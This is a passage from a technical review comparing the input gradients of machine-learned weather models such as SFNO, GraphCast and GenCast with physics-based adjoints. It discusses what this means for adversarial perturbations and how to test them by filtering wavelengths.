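which is 1 for matching patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. To first order, a perturbation of size ε along ĝ changes J by ε|ĝ| in the learned model and by cε|g| in the physics-based one. No perturbation of that size can change J by more than ε|g| in the physics-based model, so c is the fraction of the greatest possible physical effect that the attack achieves.

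Two gradients can differ somewhat without either being wrong. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) compares gradients with respect to the strength of an intervention in five bands, computed from twelve weather states in one model. A single state's gradient was typically 9° from the average of all twelve at 14 days, which loses about 1% of the achievable effect, and 41° at 28 days, which loses 24%. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), small changes to a learned model's input moved the gradient's peak three to four times as far after five forecast steps as after one, while the prediction error stayed below 1.5%. If a learned model and an adjoint start from different analyses, their gradients may therefore peak in slightly different places.

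### Cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They used SFNO, an updated version of FourCastNet with 73 variables on a 0.25° grid. They started it from ERA5 at 12 UTC on 26 February, ran six 6-hour steps and computed the gradient of the average kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay at hour 36. They compared the result with the same sensitivity from Doyle and colleagues (2014), who had used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. That adjoint includes clouds, rain and convection, which matter here because Xynthia formed on the edge of an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air from the tropics.

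The two models agree on the main features. Both are most sensitive to moisture in a filament about 40 km wide that runs along the atmospheric river from west of the Azores toward Portugal. Adding moisture there and removing it on either side strengthens the later wind. The temperature sensitivity follows the same filament, and the sensitivity to north-south wind at 700 hPa has a similar S-shaped pattern off Portugal in both models. In a vertical slice, both have a positive and a negative band of sensitivity between the surface and 450 hPa, leaning against the slope of the warm front. When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, SFNO's pattern moved west, as expected in a westerly flow.

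SFNO's sensitivities have lower peaks and coarser patterns than those of COAMPS, although its grid is finer than the 45 km grid used for COAMPS. The total sensitivity over the map is similar, which Baño-Medina and colleagues explain by weak sensitivities to irrelevant features. SFNO also has a positive sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which they know of no physical reason.

SFNO is far more sensitive to geopotential than to any other variable, which is the most important finding for attacks. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same in typhoons Lupit and Nuri. COAMPS has no equivalent sensitivity because it derives geopotential from other variables, so an attacker cannot change the height of a pressure surface on its own. In SFNO an attacker can, and following the gradient would put much of δ into the heights. Geostrophic adjustment would remove most of such a perturbation at the scale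 of ordinary weather systems unless the wind changed to match.

Baño-Medina and colleagues also built a perturbation from the gradient. They multiplied the gradient at each point by the square of the change in that variable over the 36 hours, then scaled the result to match typical analysis errors, which reach about 1 m/s and 1 K. Adding this perturbation to the initial state raised the kinetic energy in the bay by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². Subtracting it lowered the energy by about as much, so the growth was close to linear. The changes followed the storm across the Atlantic, and the same perturbation had almost no effect when shifted 20° west. Sea-level pressure responded less than in COAMPS, which the researchers interpreted as a possible sign of inconsistent links between variables.

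These forward runs are weaker evidence than the maps. SFNO's perturbation was run only in SFNO, and the adjoint's only in COAMPS. Running SFNO's perturbation in COAMPS would have shown directly whether its effect is physical. The weighting also removes the gradient wherever the weather barely changed, so the perturbation follows the weather more closely than one from an attack with a uniform limit. The map comparison is limited too, because it was made by eye, for a single storm, and between relative humidity in one model and specific humidity in the other. SFNO's training data included that storm, Xynthia, but overfitting is unlikely to explain the agreement because the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples.

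*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports the broadest evidence so far. Learned and physics-based sensitivities had a correlation of 0.7 or more in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. The slides don't break this down by variable or scale. If the correlation is close to c, the cosine similarity between the two gradients, a perturbation δ along the learned gradient would have at least 70% of the greatest first-order effect possible for its size in the physics-based model. But at c = 0.7, only 49% of the squared size of δ lies along the physical gradient. The other 51% has no first-order effect on the target in the physics-based model, so δ could contain a great deal of unphysical structure even when the gradients match well.

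Doyle and Lloveras also computed five-day sensitivities for Storm Pedro (February 2026) with the 1° version of GraphCast. The patterns tilt upstream with height, and perturbations built from them initially grow mainly by drawing energy from horizontal temperature contrasts, as singular vectors do. Because adjoints are unreliable at five days, this shows agreement with theory but is not a direct comparison with an adjoint.

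### Six-hour tests of GraphCast and NeuralGCM

An earlier study, *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024), was much less favourable. It compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with MPAS-A, a physics-based model with an adjoint, over six hours on 1 January 2022 to find out whether weather services could use the gradients of learned models to make analyses.

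The first perturbation changed the eastward wind at a single point in the core of the jet stream, at 250 hPa. A signal moved downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but its distance and strength differed between the two, and the downstream responses at jet level had opposite signs. GraphCast also kept a strong response at exactly the original point, extending up and down, while MPAS-A had no response there.

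Next, they computed the sensitivity of the temperature at that point to the state six hours earlier. The sensitivity to the earlier temperature lay upstream in MPAS-A but only at the point itself in GraphCast. A jet of 50 m/s carries air about 1,080 km in six hours, so GraphCast's pattern cannot be right. GraphCast's sensitivity to the earlier wind extended upstream much as in MPAS-A, but with noise at many levels.

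GraphCast's humidity sensitivity was about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's. This difference is weaker evidence against GraphCast than it appears, because the MPAS-A adjoint covers only the resolved flow and so leaves out condensation, the main way humidity affects a storm. GraphCast's strongest humidity sensitivities were above 250 hPa, where the air is nearly dry. Networks work in normalized units, and a normalized unit of humidity at that height is a tiny amount of water, so converting the gradient to physical units makes it look very large.

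NeuralGCM did better horizontally, with recognizable upstream patterns, but it too had noise at various levels, especially in temperature.

Two checks rule out a programming error in GraphCast's gradient. As Tian and colleagues shrank a perturbation, the difference between two ordinary GraphCast runs approached the tangent-linear prediction. The tangent-linear and adjoint calculations also satisfied, to 15 digits, the identity that links them. The unphysical features therefore come from GraphCast itself. A 2026 successor study by Tian, Holdaway and Kleist has "fundamental limitations" in its title.

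The target and lead time may explain much of the contrast with the Xynthia results. Tian and colleagues used a single grid point, while Baño-Medina and colleagues averaged over a box of about 500 points, which suppresses point-scale noise. Fast-growing structures can dominate the gradient at 36 hours, whereas features that persist stand out at six hours. The choice of model is probably not the main cause, since Doyle and Lloveras got good agreement with GraphCast at longer lead times. The main attacks on GenCast are an intermediate case, with a favourable two-day lead time but a single city as the target.

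### A benchmark with a matched adjoint

A learned model and a physics-based model may disagree because they differ in resolution, variables or physical processes. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same two-dimensional simulation for the training data and, through its adjoint, for the reference gradient. The simulation was of Rayleigh-Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid layer heated from below and cooled from above.

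Chen and colleagues trained four networks on the same 50 simulated trajectories, with the same loss and optimizer, and tested them on another 20. J was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps, but their gradients differed widely:

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative gradient error | Cosine similarity c | Physical effect of a small attack, relative to its effect in the network |
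|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 | 0.15 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 | 0.15 |

The relative error is E = |ĝ − g|/|g|, so a gradient of zero everywhere would score 1. Three of the four networks have a larger average error than that. The last column is a rough estimate from the reported averages. If r = |ĝ|/|g|, then solving E² = 1 + r² − 2rc gives r, and a small attack changes the simulation's forecast c/r times as much as the network's. A small attack on the Swin Transformer would change the network's forecast about seven times as much as the simulation's.

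In the simulation, the temperature sensitivity forms a continuous band of mostly one sign along the side of the rising or sinking fluid that later reaches the target. The best network reproduces this band. FNO adds spurious fine structure, AFNO produces a displaced and noisy pattern, and the Swin Transformer breaks the band into patches of mixed sign.

Chen and colleagues then ran an ensemble of finite perturbations through the simulation and all four networks. Each network responded almost as its gradient predicted, so the errors come from what the networks learned, not from the linear approximation.

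The original FourCastNet uses AFNO, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi use architectures related to the Swin Transformer. The scores do not transfer to those models, which train on far more data and learn a different system. But the scores do show that a network can forecast accurately even when its gradient is mostly wrong.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found a similar mismatch in the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. Their network explained 99.99% of the variance, but its sensitivities could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were most accurate.

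### Checks without a physics-based adjoint

No trusted adjoint exists for El Niño forecasts, so Chen and colleagues indirectly checked the gradients of CTEFNet, a network that takes in 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data and predicts a Pacific temperature index for the next 24. They averaged the gradients over 11 El Niño events and kept only statistically significant points. About nine months ahead, the forecast depends on a warm eastern Pacific, westerly winds over the tropical Pacific and a cool tropical North Atlantic, all known precursors of El Niño. The pattern held when they left out the strongest events one at a time, and the gradients correctly predicted CTEFNet's response to finite perturbations.

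This supports using averaged gradients to study El Niño, but it is weak evidence about attacks. An attacker follows the gradient for one date, and averaging over events removes much of the noise that such a gradient may contain. The finite perturbations also followed observed anomaly patterns, so they did not test the response to unnatural changes.

In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) examined where the sensitivity of midlatitude forecast errors was located in their own 3° model. It lay upstream, with almost no contribution from the tropics. Correcting the tropics toward ERA5 during the forecast also had a negligible effect on midlatitude skill, so the two methods agree about how the model behaves. They mention an earlier network whose temperature forecasts depended on regions too far away to matter. Checking location can expose a faulty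 gradient like this, but a gradient that passes may still have the wrong sign or scale.

A finite-difference check tests only whether the computed gradient predicts how the model's own output changes. This is useful for generative models, whose gradients are hard to compute. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) applied the check to cBottle, which generates atmospheric states from sea surface temperatures, the date and time, and random noise. They computed the gradient by solving an adjoint equation backward through the noise levels, and kept the noise fixed between runs. The gradient predicted changes in the modeled sunlight reflected from a patch of the North Atlantic with a typical error of 0.76 W/m².

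Dobra and colleagues point out that a gradient can pass this check and still be unphysical. The sensitivities they computed for the global radiation balance to sea surface temperature were 10 to 100 times as large in the Pacific as in earlier physics-based work, but similar in other oceans. They suspect that cBottle relies heavily on the day of the year. For GenCast, the narrower question also matters, because the attack by Imgrund and colleagues only approximates the gradient.

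In *Fuxi-en4dvar*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used FuXi's gradient in place of an adjoint for data assimilation and reported analysis increments that respect physical balance. But that balance may come from the background-error covariance matrix, which they built from an ensemble of forecasts, rather than from the gradient.

### What training leaves undetermined

Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues, in *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, started from the idea that an accurate neural copy of a physical scheme would directly provide the scheme's tangent-linear and adjoint versions. A network's derivative is easy to compute, but it can be inaccurate even when the outputs are accurate. For example, if a network's output differs from the truth by 0.01 sin(100x), the output is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope can be off by as much as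 1.

Accuracy on natural states also does not test a network's response to every perturbation. Suppose that hydrostatic balance makes a layer's temperature T and thickness z equal in normalized units throughout the training data, and that the target also equals T. A network that computes aT + bz is then perfectly accurate on these data whenever a + b = 1. Networks with (a, b) = (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) both meet this condition and respond correctly to any balanced perturbation. A perturbation of size ε can change the output by at most ε√(a² + b²), which is 0.7ε for the first network and 3.6ε for the second. The perturbation that most increases the second network's output raises T and lowers z, which violates hydrostatic balance.

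If this explanation is right, learned gradients should be worst for combinations of variables that never occur in nature. SFNO's reliance on geopotential is consistent with this, since the heights in ERA5 repeat much of the information in the temperatures. GraphCast's response to a wind change at a single point is also consistent, but neither case rules out other causes. A direct test would split a learned gradient into balanced and unbalanced parts and compare each with an adjoint.

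Training on squared error also tends to make gradients smaller and smoother where the input leaves the future uncertain, because the best forecast is then an average over possible outcomes, and its gradient is an average too. Penny (2026), in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, argues that training toward the mean forecast suppresses growing perturbations in the gradient. This would explain SFNO's low peaks and coarse patterns, but not the results of the convection benchmark, where the current state fully determines the next one and three of the networks have gradients that are probably too large.

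### The imprint of the architecture

Chen and colleagues trained all four networks on the same data with the same procedure, so neither can explain why the gradients differ so much. They suggest that the Fourier-based networks lose localized pathways when they discard or thin out parts of the spectrum, and that the Swin Transformer fragments its gradient by dividing the grid into windows. They call both explanations hypotheses because the networks may also differ in size and in how smoothly their components respond.

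GraphCast's network outputs a change, which the model adds to the current state. A spike at one grid point therefore passes through to the next state unless the network outputs an equal and opposite spike. Training does little to teach the network to cancel spikes this way, because isolated spikes do not occur in ERA5. This could well explain the response that Tian and colleagues found at the original point, in which case both architecture and training contribute to it.

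In NeuralGCM, a conventional solver moves air horizontally, while the neural network works on each vertical column separately. The horizontal sensitivities look physical and the noise appears across vertical levels, as one would expect if it came from the network. Tian and colleagues also consider the network the likely source.

Dobra and colleagues saw tile-shaped artifacts in cBottle's gradients when they used long-term average sea surface temperatures as input. *FastNet* notes that the form these artifacts take in forecasts depends on the architecture. The clearest example is in Vonich and Hakim's adjustments to GraphCast's initial state, which show a faint web along the model's mesh. Following those gradients cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, so a gradient can be very useful even when it contains artifacts of the network's structure.

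Weather systems move from one date to the next while the mesh stays fixed, so pooling many dates blurs the weather and leaves the mesh visible. Computing the standard deviation of adversarial perturbations over many dates and targets would likewise reveal any part of δ tied to the mesh.

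## How learned models respond to small-scale noise

The faint mesh pattern in Vonich and Hakim's adjustments shows that an optimizer can put traces of a network into a perturbation δ, but not that those traces change the forecast. The term "blind spot" obscures this point because it covers two opposite faults in a learned model, insensitivity to a change that the real atmosphere would amplify and oversensitivity to one that the atmosphere would damp.

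An attack can exploit a fault in the network only if the network is oversensitive, because a change that the network damps cannot move the forecast toward the target. Insensitivity can still alter what δ looks like by letting noise that doesn't help the attack build up.

### How useless noise builds up

The target loss J depends on δ only through the forecast. If the network removes a fine ripple in δ during its first step, the ripple barely changes J, so optimizing J does little to remove it from δ.

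The optimizer's step rule can itself create the ripple. Vonich and Hakim use Adam, a common method that divides the gradient for each input value by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so input values with tiny gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is a smooth wave 3,000 km long, that step is a square wave, with 19% of its variance at shorter wavelengths (1,000 km, 600 km and so on). Where the gradient is only faint noise, Adam scales the noise up to the size of a normal step.

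Small-scale noise can make up most of the variance of δ yet contribute almost nothing to the attack. For example, 80% of the variance might lie at short wavelengths, where waves change J only a fiftieth as much as long waves of the same amplitude. Because amplitude scales with the square root of variance, the contributions of the short and long waves would be in the ratio √0.8/50 to √0.2, or 0.018 to 0.447. The short waves would then account for only 4% of the effect on J. The spectrum of δ would not show this, because it measures only the variance at each wavelength.

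### Testing each band of wavelengths

A filtering experiment can separate the useful part of δ from the rest. The first step is to split δ into bands, for instance wavelengths above 1,000 km, from 450 to 1,000 km, and below 450 km. On the sphere this means computing the spherical harmonic weights of δ, setting those outside the band to zero and transforming back. Running the forecast with one band δ_b alone gives that band's share of the effect:

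e_b = [J(X + δ_b) − J(X)] / [J(X + δ) − J(X)].

The second run uses δ with that band removed. If the forecast responds linearly, the loss of effect in this run equals e_b, and the shares of all the bands add up to 1. If the bands interact, the two runs give different estimates of the band's effect, and the second run better shows whether the attack depends on the band.

The first-order change in J splits by wavenumber, as variance does, and each wavenumber's contribution can be estimated without new forecasts. Total wavenumber n contributes the sum over m of g_n^m δ_n^m, where g_n^m and δ_n^m are the spherical harmonic coefficients of the gradient (per unit area) and the perturbation.

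The experiment needs a control that replaces a band with random noise of the same spectrum, to test whether the particular pattern matters or any noise of that size and scale would have the same effect. GenCast's forecasts differ even when the input is the same, so its runs must all use the same random numbers or be averaged in large numbers. For models that take two states as input, the filter must act on both.

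If the attack still works after the short waves are removed from δ, the noise is irrelevant and only the broad part needs explaining. If the attack fails, the forecast depends on fine structure, but this doesn't prove that the learned model is faulty, because compact disturbances also grow in physics-based models. Testing for a fault would also require adding the short-wave part to a physics-based model.

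Hartmann, Buizza and Palmer did something similar for singular vectors in the 1990s by restricting the initial perturbation to only large or only small scales. But they computed a new optimal perturbation for each range of scales instead of filtering an existing one. Vonich and Hakim's November 2026 study does not filter δ by band either, though one of its experiments comes close.

### The missing growth of tiny errors

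The best-documented fault of learned models at small scales is that they are not sensitive enough to small errors. In a physics-based model with a fine grid, tiny errors grow fastest in thunderstorms, spread outward as gravity waves and eventually disturb the large-scale flow. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so making the analysis more accurate improves the forecast less and less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. It is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at the same rate whatever their size.

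Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this growth in Pangu-Weather and did not find it. According to LMU Munich, Craig's university, such a model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

In 2026, Selz and Craig extended the test to six learned models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They took five samples of the uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021, shrank them to a thousandth of their size and used them to perturb each model's starting conditions. In ICON, a German physics-based model, on a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The differences in wind speed therefore grew about 300-fold, from 0.1% of ordinary analysis uncertainty to about a third of it.

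Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth, and neither did FourCastNet (version 2) or NeuralGCM when they ran on a CPU. Growth was faster in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU, in GraphCast on either kind of hardware, and in GenCast, which ran only on GPUs. GraphCast came closest to ICON. Selz and Craig attribute the faster growth in these learned models to numerical noise. The differences did not cluster in rainy areas as they did in ICON, and at small scales they levelled off at less than a tenth of the physical limit. After about two days, the differences grew at similar rates in all the models, learned and physics-based, so the insensitivity applies to small, early errors and not to the growth of ordinary weather systems.

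In the filtering experiment, a weak band of δ may change a GraphCast or GenCast forecast by no more than rounding differences do. A control run with a far smaller perturbation would show how large this numerical noise is.

Selz and Craig cite an estimate that fast small-scale growth dominates once initial errors fall below about 10% of their present size. The attack on GenCast uses perturbations of 2% to 7% of the background error, which is around or below this threshold. In the real atmosphere, thunderstorms would therefore add fast-growing differences to those caused by δ. A single pair of forecasts from a storm-resolving model would be a poor check on such an attack, because much of the difference between them could be unrelated to the structure of δ.

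### Why the growth is missing

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing growth of small errors to training data that leave out fast processes and small scales. They tested this in the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, which couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones, by training networks with the same design and loss function on different selections of the data. A network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

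Both networks were trained on squared error. This counts against the idea that learned models suppress growing perturbations mainly because they are trained toward an average outcome, which Penny raised about gradients.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison in a full weather model, Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They started each version from the same smooth random perturbations and computed spectra of the differences. With 24-hour and 6-hour steps, small perturbations grew sharply in the first step and then slowly, with little change in the shape of the spectrum. With 1-hour steps, they grew fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones, much as in a physics-based model.

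The 1-hour version was too sensitive. At the smallest scales, its differences exceeded the physical limit of twice the variance of ERA5. Its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Versions of one model trained on the same reanalysis can thus range from insensitive to oversensitive, depending on the length of the time step. Fine noise that would have no effect on the 24-hour version might well be useful in an attack on the 1-hour version.

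Some researchers question whether the missing growth is a fault. Vonich and Hakim found initial states from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about 30 days, and argued that small scales may affect large ones only weakly. If so, a learned model that damps small errors is more realistic than Selz and Craig suppose. In November 2026, however, Vonich and Hakim wrote that newer experiments made them less certain of this interpretation, because the long forecasts could partly reflect overfitting to each weather sequence.

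### Energy spectra of the newer ensemble models

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026) compares four learned ensemble models with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each ensemble had 50 members and started on the June 2021 date that Selz and Craig used. The paper reports the energy of the differences between members at 500 hPa and the change in the energy of the wind itself at that level.

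| Model | Differences between members near 400 km (n = 100) | Change in wind energy at short wavelengths by 108 hours |
|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | At their upper limit from the start | Falls |
| NeuralGCM | More than ten times too weak, and no growth toward the limit | Falls, but too little |
| FourCastNet 3 | Close to IFS-ENS | Near zero, with an artificial peak at n = 100 |
| AIFS-ENS | Close to IFS-ENS | Rises |
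| GenCast | Close to IFS-ENS | Rises |

At wavelengths below about 400 km, where NeuralGCM's spectrum is flat like that of white noise, its differences shrink during the first few hours, as expected if the model damps that noise. GenCast's differences are realistic in size, but energy accumulates at short wavelengths when it should drain away. The paper suggests that this happens because GenCast builds each forecast step from spatially uncorrelated noise. It also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which the differences between GenCast's ensemble members grew too slowly at the largest and smallest scales.

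These results bear only indirectly on attacks. The learned models generated their ensembles from a single analysis using internal random numbers, so the spectra describe the spread from that internal noise, not the response to a change in the input. Price and colleagues did vary GenCast's input, and its accuracy scores barely changed when they started all members from one analysis instead of from perturbed ones. Random errors of realistic size evidently matter little to GenCast's average performance, yet an optimized perturbation smaller than the background error can produce a false flood forecast.

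### White noise in the input

Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, tested the response to input noise directly. They added an independent random number to every input value, with a standard deviation equal to that of the variable itself, and compared the forecast with one from the clean input. Their results divide the models much as Selz and Craig's do:

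| Model | Response to a tiny, smooth perturbation (Selz and Craig) | Response to strong white noise (Lehmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No fast growth | Removes the noise and returns to realistic weather |
| FourCastNet 2 (SFNO) | No fast growth on an ordinary processor | Removes the noise and returns to realistic weather |
| Pangu-Weather | No fast growth | Reduces the noise but ends in unrealistic fields |
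| GraphCast | Fast growth from numerical noise | Severely disturbed forecast |
| AIFS | Not tested | Severely disturbed forecast |

Aurora even returned to realistic weather when Lehmann and colleagues replaced its input with a picture of a cat. In GraphCast, the error grew exponentially from early on. Two-year runs gave similar results. By the time GraphCast's 500 hPa height field became unstable, after 274 days, its energy at wavelengths below 250 km was about 300 times that of ERA5. The excess began at small scales and spread to intermediate ones. This is a kind of oversensitivity, but it took months to develop, which is too slow for an attack on a two-day forecast.

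The noise in this experiment was also very strong, with a standard deviation at least 14 times the limit in the attack on GenCast. This strong noise in all variables overwhelmed GraphCast, but the model damps faint noise in the height field. Vonich and Hakim added white noise to the geopotential alone, at about a quarter of the typical analysis error, in 20 forecasts from 2020. The resulting error in the 500 hPa height shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from the third day, as errors do in ordinary weather systems.

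*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and Aurora change large scales in their early layers and smaller scales in later ones. A network that works in this order could rebuild fine detail from the broad pattern at each step and lose any fine detail in the input, though this is a conjecture.

Even clear damping of random noise does not rule out an attack through small scales. White noise is spread over thousands of patterns, so it measures an average response. Suppose that a network shrinks 9,999 out of 10,000 small-scale patterns to a tenth of their size and amplifies the last one 50-fold. White noise then comes out at

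√[(50² + 9,999 × 0.1²) / 10,000] ≈ 0.51

times its original size, so the network appears to remove noise. An optimizer would find the one pattern that grows. Only an optimized perturbation can test for this kind of oversensitivity.

Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for another. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, gave FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO four kinds of input perturbation, two of them random fields and two based on growing errors in the models' own forecasts. The choice of model affected ensemble quality more than the choice of perturbation did. The random fields were smooth, not grid-scale noise, so this finding concerns broader perturbations.

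### Initial states optimized for better forecasts

In 2024, Vonich and Hakim first optimized an initial state to bring a forecast of the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave closer to the observed weather. Adjusting GraphCast's initial state cut the ten-day error by 85%. The adjusted state improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast by a similar amount, which suggested that the adjustments had mainly corrected errors in the analysis.

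Their larger study, with 732 start times in 2020, did not support this. They minimized the error over every six-hourly state of the forecast, starting with a two-day forecast and lengthening it three days at a time to 14 days, for 400 steps in all. GraphCast's ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. But in Pangu-Weather the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

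Part of this gap is technical. Pangu-Weather takes in one state rather than GraphCast's two, does not use vertical velocity, and needs the adjusted state on a finer grid. These differences cannot explain the whole gap, since the heat wave forecast improved in Pangu-Weather despite them. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct the analysis and partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors.

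They also ask whether their method amounts to an adversarial attack, and give several reasons to doubt it. Their argument that attacks maximize a loss, whereas their procedure minimizes one, is weak because an attack toward a chosen false forecast also minimizes a loss. They point out that the optimization reaches about the same lower limit in all cases, even with ten times as many steps, but this shows that it converges reliably, which a good attack would also do. A better argument is that the adjusted forecast has to match 56 consecutive states of the whole globe, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if a fault in the network produced that match. However, the procedure can adjust millions of input values, so the match need not come from a single fault.

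Their last argument is that the average adjustment makes physical sense, since it strengthens the tropical overturning circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding this average to the ERA5 states reduced the forecast error by only 1% to 2%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the part of each adjustment specific to its date, and the physical plausibility of the average is little evidence that this part is plausible too.

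The reported sizes of the adjustments allow a rough check of whether they are in geostrophic balance. The 500 hPa height adjustments have a typical standard deviation of 5.0 m, which at 45° latitude and a wavelength of 3,000 km would require wind adjustments of about 1 m/s. At 200 hPa, where winds are usually stronger, the eastward and northward adjustments are 0.39 and 0.28 m/s, or about 0.5 m/s combined. Either the height adjustments mostly have wavelengths longer than 6,000 km, or a good part of them has no matching wind. This evidence is weak because the comparison uses global averages from two different levels.

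### The penalty on small-scale noise

In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim attribute the fine noise in their optimized states to the tendency of learned models to remove noise, citing Lehmann and colleagues. They count error only from the first forecast step onward, so noise that disappears during that step hardly affects it. The explanation is plausible, but Lehmann and colleagues found that GraphCast, the model used in the 2026 study, did not remove strong noise. Vonich and Hakim's own experiment with faint noise in the height field supports the explanation better.

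To suppress the noise, they add a penalty to the loss:

μ Σ cos φ (∇²δ)²,

where φ is latitude, the sum runs over all grid points and variables, and μ is a small constant. The Laplacian ∇² measures how far each value departs from the average of its neighbours. Since it scales with n(n+1), the penalty on a given amplitude grows roughly as the fourth power of n. A ripple at n = 100 costs about 8,000 times as much as a wave of the same amplitude at n = 10.

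This experiment comes close to a filtering test because the penalty acts as a soft filter during the optimization. With the penalty in place and nearly all of the correction assigned to the initial state, the adjusted states still cut GraphCast's 500 hPa height error by 75% over ten days. Most of the improvement evidently does not require strong small-scale noise. A matched run without the penalty and a spectrum showing how much noise the penalty removed would make the evidence firmer.

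The same adjusted states improved Pangu-Weather by only 13%. If the penalty worked as intended, the part of δ that is specific to GraphCast is not just fine noise, so a fairly smooth perturbation can also be tailored to one network.

### Accepting only changes that help a second model

Vonich and Hakim then tried to separate corrections of the analysis from compensation for GraphCast's errors. They let the optimizer change both the initial state and a small set of corrections to GraphCast's weights. At each step it proposed a change to the initial state, and the procedure accepted the change only if the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather improved. If only GraphCast's improved, the step went into the weights instead. The experiment covered 36 start dates in 2017. The table gives the average reduction in the error of the 500 hPa height over ten days:

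| Adjustment to the initial state | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| With the smoothness penalty, nearly all correction in the initial state | 75% | 13% |
| Without the acceptance rule | 79% | 14% |
| With the acceptance rule | 31% | 21% |

The rule narrowed the gap between the models from 64 to 10 percentage points. GraphCast lost little overall, because its error still fell by 75% with the corrected weights added. But the new weights hardly helped without the matching initial state. Applied to ERA5 alone, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day and made it 9% worse on the fifth.

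Few of the proposed changes passed. When the optimizer worked on five-day forecasts, 17% of the steps changed the initial state, 45% changed the weights, and the rest brought no improvement. For ten-day forecasts, the share that changed the initial state fell to 10%.

The reduction from 79% to 31% is more informative than Pangu-Weather's rise from 14% to 21%, because it shows how much of GraphCast's improvement depended on changes that did not help Pangu-Weather. The rule practically guarantees some improvement in Pangu-Weather, since it selects changes by that model's error on the same dates and variable that the table reports. Stopping the ordinary optimization early did better than the rule on half of the dates. A third model or independent observations would give a fairer test. Both models also learned from ERA5, so the rule can miss errors they share.

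### From better forecasts to attacks

Because attacks use the same procedure, their δ may also contain noise that has no effect, so a speckled map of δ is weak evidence that the attack depends on the speckle. A smoothness penalty could remove much of this noise, possibly without weakening the attack much. The smoother δ would look more natural but could be just as specific to the network.

Attacks may transfer between models even less well than Vonich and Hakim's adjustments. Part of each adjustment probably corrects a real error in ERA5, and a better analysis should help any good model. An attack aims for a false forecast, so it lacks this reason to transfer. But attacks usually target one place a few days ahead, and at lead times of about two days the gradients of learned and physics-based models often agree well, which could help attacks transfer. Continued optimization in GraphCast eventually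 made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse, so an attack with a few steps is likely to be less specific to its network than one with hundreds.

Researchers could also use the acceptance rule to study attacks by keeping only the steps that move a second model toward the same false forecast, then measuring how much of the effect remains. If the second model were physics-based, what remains would be a reasonable estimate of the attack's physical effect.

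Vonich and Hakim used a 1° version of GraphCast to minimize forecast error over the whole globe and many days. Small-scale perturbations have little influence on that error. They could matter much more for a two-day forecast of rainfall in a single city from GenCast, which generates its forecasts from noise. Filtering the GenCast perturbations by wavelength would show whether they do, and would take only a few extra forecasts per case.

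## Attacks constrained to be smooth, local or concentrated at short wavelengths

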